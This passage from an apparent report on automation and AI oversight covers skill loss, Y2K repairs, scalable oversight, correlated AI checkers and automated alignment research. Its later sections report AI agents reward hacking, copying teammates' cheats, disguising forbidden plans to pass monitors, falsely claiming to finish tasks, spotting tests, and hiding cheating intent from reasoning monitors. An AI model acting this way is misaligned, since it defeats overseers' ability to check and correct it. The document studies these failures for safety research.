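The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on their attention would have been strongest. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI. If they paid little attention to it, they had little chance to come to depend on it. The Norwegian study also excluded the smallest polyps, and three of its less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

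Other studies offer some evidence against skill loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors were also gaining experience. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later performance of only six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better. Overall, the evidence that AI makes endoscopists worse is suggestive but weak. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI for a year and then tested everyone without it would provide much stronger evidence.

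### Skills that nobody missed

Some people never learn to check a tool's work. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, which Lenharo describes, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67 percent. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to review what an AI writes. The trial covered one short task, so it does not show how much engineers learn over a year with AI.

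Accountants at a Finnish company discovered that they had lost skills only after their managers took away a program they relied on. For about ten years, they had used this specialised program to calculate how the firm's equipment and other long-term assets lost value, and to fill in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with those involved.

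Before the change, the accountants could not list everything they needed from the new system, because they did not know everything the old one did. The company left out one function it considered a luxury, which had allocated differences between two sets of depreciation figures. The accountants took a year or more to notice that nobody was doing this and that the balance sheet did not match.

They recovered by copying the old program's forms into spreadsheets, writing manuals, taking courses and hiring the program's maker as a consultant. One of them had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to regain.

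The case is based on only three people who had used both systems, but it shows how skill loss can stay hidden, since neither the tax office nor the auditors had complained about the old program's reports. The program also had a built-in guide to its logic, which the accountants hardly ever opened because everything was working. Their ignorance did the company little harm while the program was correct, but if the program had made a subtle error, they would probably have signed the forms anyway.

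### The Year 2000 repairs

The people who maintained older computer systems in the 1990s understood the most famous fault in those systems well. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999 and 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000.

Storing years as two digits had been a reasonable shortcut. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that memory cost around $1 per byte in the early 1960s, so leaving out "19" saved about $2 for every date a computer held in memory. By the late 1990s, two bytes cost about two millionths of a dollar. The committee added that programmers had expected companies and governments to replace the old systems long before 2000.

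It was easy to correct one date but expensive to find every date in millions of lines of code, often decades old, and to test that the corrected programs still worked together. Early estimates of the cost were poor. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* records a 1996 estimate of $30 billion for the US government, which ended up spending a little over $8 billion. Companies' early estimates were too low. AT&T raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, according to figures the Senate committee collected. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* reports estimates of the worldwide total ranging from about $300 billion to $500 billion.

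Organisations spent most of this money to keep their systems doing in January what they had done in December, not to add new abilities. The spending is a fair measure of what replacing those systems would have cost, or at least a minimum, since owners who chose repair presumably expected replacement to cost more.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people immediately began to argue about whether the repairs had been necessary. The Senate committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said more failures had occurred abroad than the press reported, because many organisations were embarrassed to admit them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. A House subcommittee also concluded that the federal money had been well spent. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported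 that the subcommittee's chairman, Stephen Horn, argued that private firms had spent heavily too, and that their boards would not have permitted waste.

Horn's argument is weak. Boards feared lawsuits, watched their competitors and took advice from consultants who sold repairs. All of this could have led them to overspend together. Slate complained that the Senate committee avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent, and that no government, company or university had looked into it since.

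Engineers could show that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching a program fail. It remains uncertain how much of the checking was worthwhile, and whether owners of less important systems could have waited and repaired whatever broke. A comparison with organisations that did little would help answer this, but even they benefited from corrected software that other customers had pressed suppliers to provide.

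### Did computers preserve old institutions?

Weizenbaum claimed that computers had entrenched existing institutions in America. He thought the same had happened in Japan and Germany, according to a passage quoted in *Computers as conservative technologies* (Stalder, 1999).

In a 1985 interview, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), Weizenbaum gave the example of banks facing a rapidly growing number of cheques. Without computers, he said, they might have had to decentralise or divide themselves by region, which would have been a social invention instead of a technical one.

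Banking fits his claim only partly. When computers arrived, the United States had thousands of small, local banks, largely because state laws restricted branches. Since the mid-1980s, the number of banks has fallen by well over half, mostly through mergers, as legislators relaxed those laws. Computers made it easier to run a bank with branches across the country. So they did not preserve the industry's structure, but they may well have helped large banks become more powerful, which was another of his complaints.

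Weizenbaum could have replied that these changes were superficial, as he said of banking in the interview. But that would make the claim very hard to test, because he could credit the computer with preserving any bank that stayed the same and dismiss any change as superficial.

His claim is more convincing on a smaller scale, where other organisations tried the alternative. XCON let Digital keep its enormous range of options, while makers of small computers simplified their products. Hospitals and insurers now both use AI to process prior authorisation requests, which makes it easier to live with complicated rules they might otherwise have had more reason to simplify. A tool can therefore preserve a procedure by making it bearable. The procedure may still be worth keeping, since some of Digital's customers wanted the choice.

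### Dependence as the price of progress

Weizenbaum also argued that once people build a computer into an institution thoroughly enough, they cannot remove it without wrecking the institution. He admitted that this was almost a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that some decisions are irreversible. Carr (2008) quoted the passage with approval in *Eliza's World*. In a reply, the technology writer Kevin Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" in the passage. It still made sense, and Kelly concluded that people had been through such changes before and come out better for them.

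Kelly is right that a tool can be indispensable and irreversible without being harmful. People don't judge printing by how well they can still copy books by hand. But the comparison with printing is weaker when it comes to checking, because a reader can compare two copies of a book and neither will change, while the Finnish accountants could not have said whether their program was right. Engineers at AWS depended on automation just as heavily, but during the 2025 outage they could find out what it had done and undo it.

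A lost skill may also stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that American health leaders disagree. Eric Poon of Duke Health said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is missing, and asked which skills doctors need to keep. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, said he had worried that young colleagues who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer needed to, because the newer methods could deal with many of those complications.

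This is a good reason not to preserve every old skill indefinitely. But Chehade told the story with hindsight, and 20 years earlier nobody could have been sure that the technology would improve in time. Until it did, patients with complications presumably relied on older surgeons who still knew how to open an abdomen.

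## Using AI to oversee AI

People who supervise AI systems increasingly have to check machines that decide faster and better than they do, a task Bainbridge called impossible. An AI system can write more in a day than its users can read, and some of its work is too difficult for them to judge no matter how long they spend on it. Scalable oversight refers to methods intended to let people supervise such work, usually with help from other AI systems.

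The volume of research that AI produces can make it hard to check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which AI agents devised 1,601 methods for training language models to behave better. Most took about half an hour to run, so repeating them all would take one machine about 800 hours. A person who spent an hour reading about each would need 40 working weeks. Difficulty is a separate problem, because extra time does not help a reader who cannot tell a sound proof from a faulty one.

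*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the oversight that AI development needs minus the oversight it gets. AI that does AI research could widen the gap by producing more to check, or narrow it by helping with the checking. A company could also have the means to check its systems but choose not to because of the cost.

### How the methods work

| Method | What people start with | What the AI systems do | What people get |
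|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | An answer | A model looks for mistakes in it | A list of suspected mistakes |
| Debate | A question with two possible answers | Two models argue for opposite answers | A transcript, from which a judge picks an answer |
| Decomposition | A task too large to judge | A model splits it into smaller questions | Small answers that somebody has to combine |
| Monitoring | A record of what a working model did | Another model looks for forbidden actions | Alarms, or a block on the action |
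| Automated alignment research | A measure of some fault in a model | Agents invent and test ways to correct the fault | A retrained model and an account of the method |

In the last row, "alignment" means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. AI code reviewers are already a common form of critique.

Debate relies on the idea that recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a 200-page report on a drug trial supports its conclusion. One model argues that it does. The other points to a table on page 140, which omits a fifth of the patients who took the drug. The judge can now read one table instead of 200 pages. Debate fails if neither model finds the flaw, or if the two cooperate to mislead the judge.

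With decomposition, the judge might instead ask one model to check each table and another to check each calculation. These separate checks can miss errors that show up only when the parts are compared. For example, a company's accounts can be correct on every page and still count a sale twice because two departments each recorded it.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) includes a short history of these ideas, most of which date from 2018 to 2023. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, and Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed training a model on answers that people assembled with help from copies of an earlier model. Jan Leike and colleagues suggested that models trained to predict people's preferences could help people judge the next, more capable model. Researchers tested AI critiques in 2022. In 2023 a group at OpenAI trained strong models on the judgements of weaker ones to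 see whether the strong models could outperform the weaker ones.

### A trusted model checks its successor

AI developers could adapt Engelbart's bootstrapping by using each model to help check the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes and criticises such a plan. People first confirm that one model, Agent 0, is not "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Agent 0 and human researchers then study Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, including on assessing Agent 2.

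The hope is that each agent will be only a little more capable than the one checking it, even if the last agent in the chain is far more capable than any person. Developers may already be doing something similar. According to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI release trained under the supervision of earlier OpenAI models.

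A long chain needs very reliable links. Suppose the plan has ten steps, each of which holds with probability 0.95 if all the earlier ones held, and a single failure ruins the plan. The probability that all ten hold is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For a 90 percent chance of success, each step would have to hold with a probability of about 0.99.

The figure of 0.95 is invented, and so is the assumption that nobody can recover from a failure. If outside reviewers caught and repaired half the failures in time, each step would hold with probability 0.975, and all ten with probability 0.78. The 0.95 is also the probability that each step holds given that the earlier ones held. If it were instead each step's overall probability, the probability that all ten hold could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on how often the failures coincided.

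Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, multiplied probabilities in the same way but estimated them from games in which one model tried to get past another. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 percent, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time.

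An overseer that far behind could cover the gap in smaller steps, by checking a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one. Whether this helps depends on the game. Suppose the final opponent's general ability is 400 points above the first overseer's, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as overseer or opponent. The table gives the chance that every step succeeds.

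| Number of steps | If models of equal ability are evenly matched | If the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

When the game favours neither side, intermediate models only add chances to fail. When it favours the overseer, two steps are better than one, but by the fourth step the extra steps have cancelled most of the gain.

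Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games against an opponent 400 points more capable than the overseer, using the best number of steps for each game. They measured general ability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
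| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a debate judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The trends with capability were more encouraging. In debates about general knowledge, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading judges. In the code game, stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

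The percentages are poor evidence about today's systems. The models are well out of date, they deceived only because the researchers told them to, and people could often see the backdoors at a glance. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites another study that also found a limit. In that study, weaker models could judge stronger ones under some conditions, but not when the gap between them was too large.

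### Checkers with the same blind spots

If one AI checker misses too much, a developer can add another. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent. But if the second misses 60 percent of whatever the first misses, both miss 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 percent. Out of 1,000 errors, the second case looks like this:

| | Second checker catches | Second checker misses | Total |
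|---|---|---|---|
| First checker catches | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| First checker misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each checker still catches 900 errors, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Adding the second checker reduces the missed errors from 100 to 60, rather than to 10. If every further checker also missed 60 percent of the remaining errors, the developer would need six checkers to do better than two independent ones.

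The 60 percent is an assumption, and the true figure will vary from task to task. But researchers have found plenty of overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

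9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025. People also disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors were minority opinions. Still, human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same measure, depending on the set of sentences.

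Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. (This differs from the 60 percent in the sum above, which concerns whether a checker misses an error at all.) More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. People will probably rely on AI checkers most when models' mistakes have become hard to see, and by then the checkers may share more of those mistakes.

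Closely related models seem to be especially poor at checking each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes two judges that researchers made from the same small model, changing only the random numbers used in training. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so the second judge added only about a tenth of a vote.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on models trained to explain the internal workings of other models. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an explainer from each. Each explainer detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss the one it had inherited. This matters for bootstrapping because a developer's new model often shares training data and methods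 with the model that checks it.

Comparing the checkers with each other also fails if they all consistently make the same mistake, because their answers won't contradict each other, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. A developer needs some evidence that does not come from a similar model, such as the result of running the program or of having a person redo part of the work.

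### Correcting faults and judging research

The project by Chen and colleagues is the most successful test of automated alignment research so far. They chose ten faults that other researchers could already measure, including deception, flattering users and giving in to tricks that get round a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results.

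A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.80 therefore counts as 0.50. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together before taking a root, a method that got 0.50 on two tests and 0 on a third would score zero, so agents could not succeed by concentrating on one easy test. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

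For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

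The comparison is unfair to the people, who had no chance to try an idea, see the result and improve it. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. The results are good evidence that agents can search for remedies quickly and cheaply once somebody has built a trustworthy test.

AI monitors also supervised the agents. Before each run, one monitor read the agent's code to make sure it did not use test data or copy a stronger model's answers. Another compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a third check of the agents' records confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of the 39, agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, they had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The monitors may have missed some cheating,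 and they used the same model as the agents.

Chen and colleagues also tried one step of bootstrapping. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so few examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing directly for the audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

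Much alignment research has no such score to aim at. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can judge which research is worth doing. They had a model write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the ratings differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77 percent of the time.

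Sixty percent of 92 pairs is about 55. Guessing would get 46 on average, and anything from 36 to 56 could easily be luck. Almost all the other models also scored in that range. In November 2026, Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance doesn't show that a model is worse than guessing, but the new results show no sign of rapid improvement.

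A low score here may not mean bad judgement, because the right answer is whatever the researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Readers discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. They noted that the models wrote little before answering and could not discuss the proposals as people had. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on a separate set of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

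### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly give a job to a team of AI agents, which could in principle check each other as they work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were instructed to make it catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

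The researchers had made it impossible to meet both the treatment requirement and the spending limit. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, the lowest possible average cost was $1,445 per patient, which was over the limit. Each agent or team had to choose between missing too many sick patients and overspending.

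Teams of agents generally chose to miss more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams did only 3 points worse. So a developer could not have predicted the size of the gap from how capable the model was, or from its results on one task.

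The records of the sepsis runs suggest why teams did worse than single agents. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they often treated the problem as somebody else's. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility in people. A single agent's advantage, averaged across the models, fell from 24 points to about 4 once the researchers adjusted for whether agents tested the program, discovered the problem and fixed it. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

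Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the complete program and able to change any part of it. The study used only Claude models, and it counted a team as safe if the team's choices were roughly those a single agent would make.

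A careful reviewer may also act too late, because other agents can learn from the work it rejects. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave 20,111 agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Honest code could not pass the test, but code that simply produced the expected answer could, although the instructions forbade this.

Only 7 percent of agents working alone broke this rule in the first experiment. After seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent broke it. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved just 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them then cheated.

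The cheating did not always spread or last. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating in some experiments. In one, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

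In both studies, agents worked in artificial situations where their goals conflicted or no honest work could pass a test. Real projects contain both problems, though presumably less often. Some of the remedies, such as naming a responsible agent or removing rejected work from the shared record, take few resources. Extra reviewers would take more, and the evidence for them is weaker.

### The argument over bootstrapping

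Bowkis and colleagues modelled their plan on those that Leike, Joshua Clymer and Joe Carlsmith have each published. The experimental case for such plans rests mainly on results like those of Chen and colleagues, who conclude that automating work on well-understood faults may soon be practical. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, and thousands of cheap agents can look for its faults, developers might find problems much faster than they would with human researchers.

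Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They worry about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is also unreliable, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models shows about a future model that would behave differently if it were more powerful. Because people trained the agents by approving work that looked right to them, any mistakes left in the agents' research will tend to be ones that people do not notice.

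They also worry about how developers would combine the evidence. Suppose the odds that a model is safe start out even, and each of ten papers doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same untested theory of how models behave, together they may be worth little more than one paper, which would leave the odds at about 2 to 1. A developer who treated them as independent would then think the model was 99.9 percent likely to be safe, when the right figure was about 67 percent. Debate and decomposition, in their present forms, include no method for combining answers that share an assumption.

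Human researchers share assumptions too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, but later experiments corrected them, and the mistake did no great harm. A developer who wrongly trusts a powerful AI system may not get the chance to correct the mistake. This is the strongest part of their argument, but it depends on how dangerous the first serious mistake would be. If failures were small and visible at first, developers could learn from them.

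The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because they could measure them, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues to explain why their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. In one, a group of agents would hide errors in a set of research papers, and people and other agents would try to find them.

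Supporters also argue from necessity. Baig and colleagues write that automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces people's ability to manage the risks. IBM made a similar argument for self-managing computers in 2001. Weizenbaum's objection to such arguments applies here too, because developers could slow down instead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants better alignment methods before AI systems build large parts of their successors by themselves. He writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 461* (2026), that the alternative is "rolling very scary dice".

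Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now support some limits on the pace of AI development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

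OpenAI has also recommended, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these documents would be as rigorous as the safety cases for aircraft, though the company concedes that this will be difficult. In November it began letting staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and monitoring from inside the company, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

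A 90-day wait would help people get through a backlog of work they know how to check. It would help much less with work they cannot judge, unless they used the time to develop better tests. Outside assessors bring different assumptions from the developer's, which is useful when errors are correlated, but they lose some of that advantage if they check the work with the same AI models.

### How AI differs from earlier tools

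Unlike XCON, an AI system can do much of its own upkeep. It can read the manual for a new disk drive, write a test and correct its instructions without waiting for a specialist. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study similarly read new papers and revised one another's methods. People still had to supply the tests, and Chen and colleagues note that these need adjusting for each model as it outgrows the old ones. Somebody also has to check the upkeep, since an agent may damage its own instructions when it edits them.

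AI also handles cases nobody planned for far better. A language model given an order that includes an unfamiliar drive will attempt it and often succeed. But when it fails, it may still produce a plausible answer or report success, as the repair agents in the Incident-Arena tests usually did.

The people who checked earlier tools, such as the technicians who built computers from XCON's diagrams, had very different blind spots from the tools. An AI checker trained on much the same text as the model it checks offers less protection, because its blind spots are likely to be closer to the model's. Human checkers still have different blind spots, but they tend to trust automated advice too much, as the students in Skitka's study did.

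Another difference is that AI models sometimes try to manipulate whoever checks their work. Rule bases and the other older tools never did, although people manipulated some of those tools, as spammers did by building link farms. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by the models' developers in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task 29 percent of the time. One of Chen and colleagues' agents planned how to describe a forbidden method so that the reviewer would approve it.

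The usual ways of testing a tool are less reliable for AI models, because some models can tell, or at least guess, when people are testing them. XCON worked the same way whether or not it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases where a model reasons about how people will grade it, and warns that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Checking a random sample of real work partly solves this problem, as long as the model cannot tell which items people will check and those people can judge them.

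Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning and was good at spotting plans to cheat. When they trained the model hard against the monitor's verdicts, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in the reasoning. Developers who want to keep such a monitor useful may therefore have to leave it out of training and correct the cheating it reports some other way.
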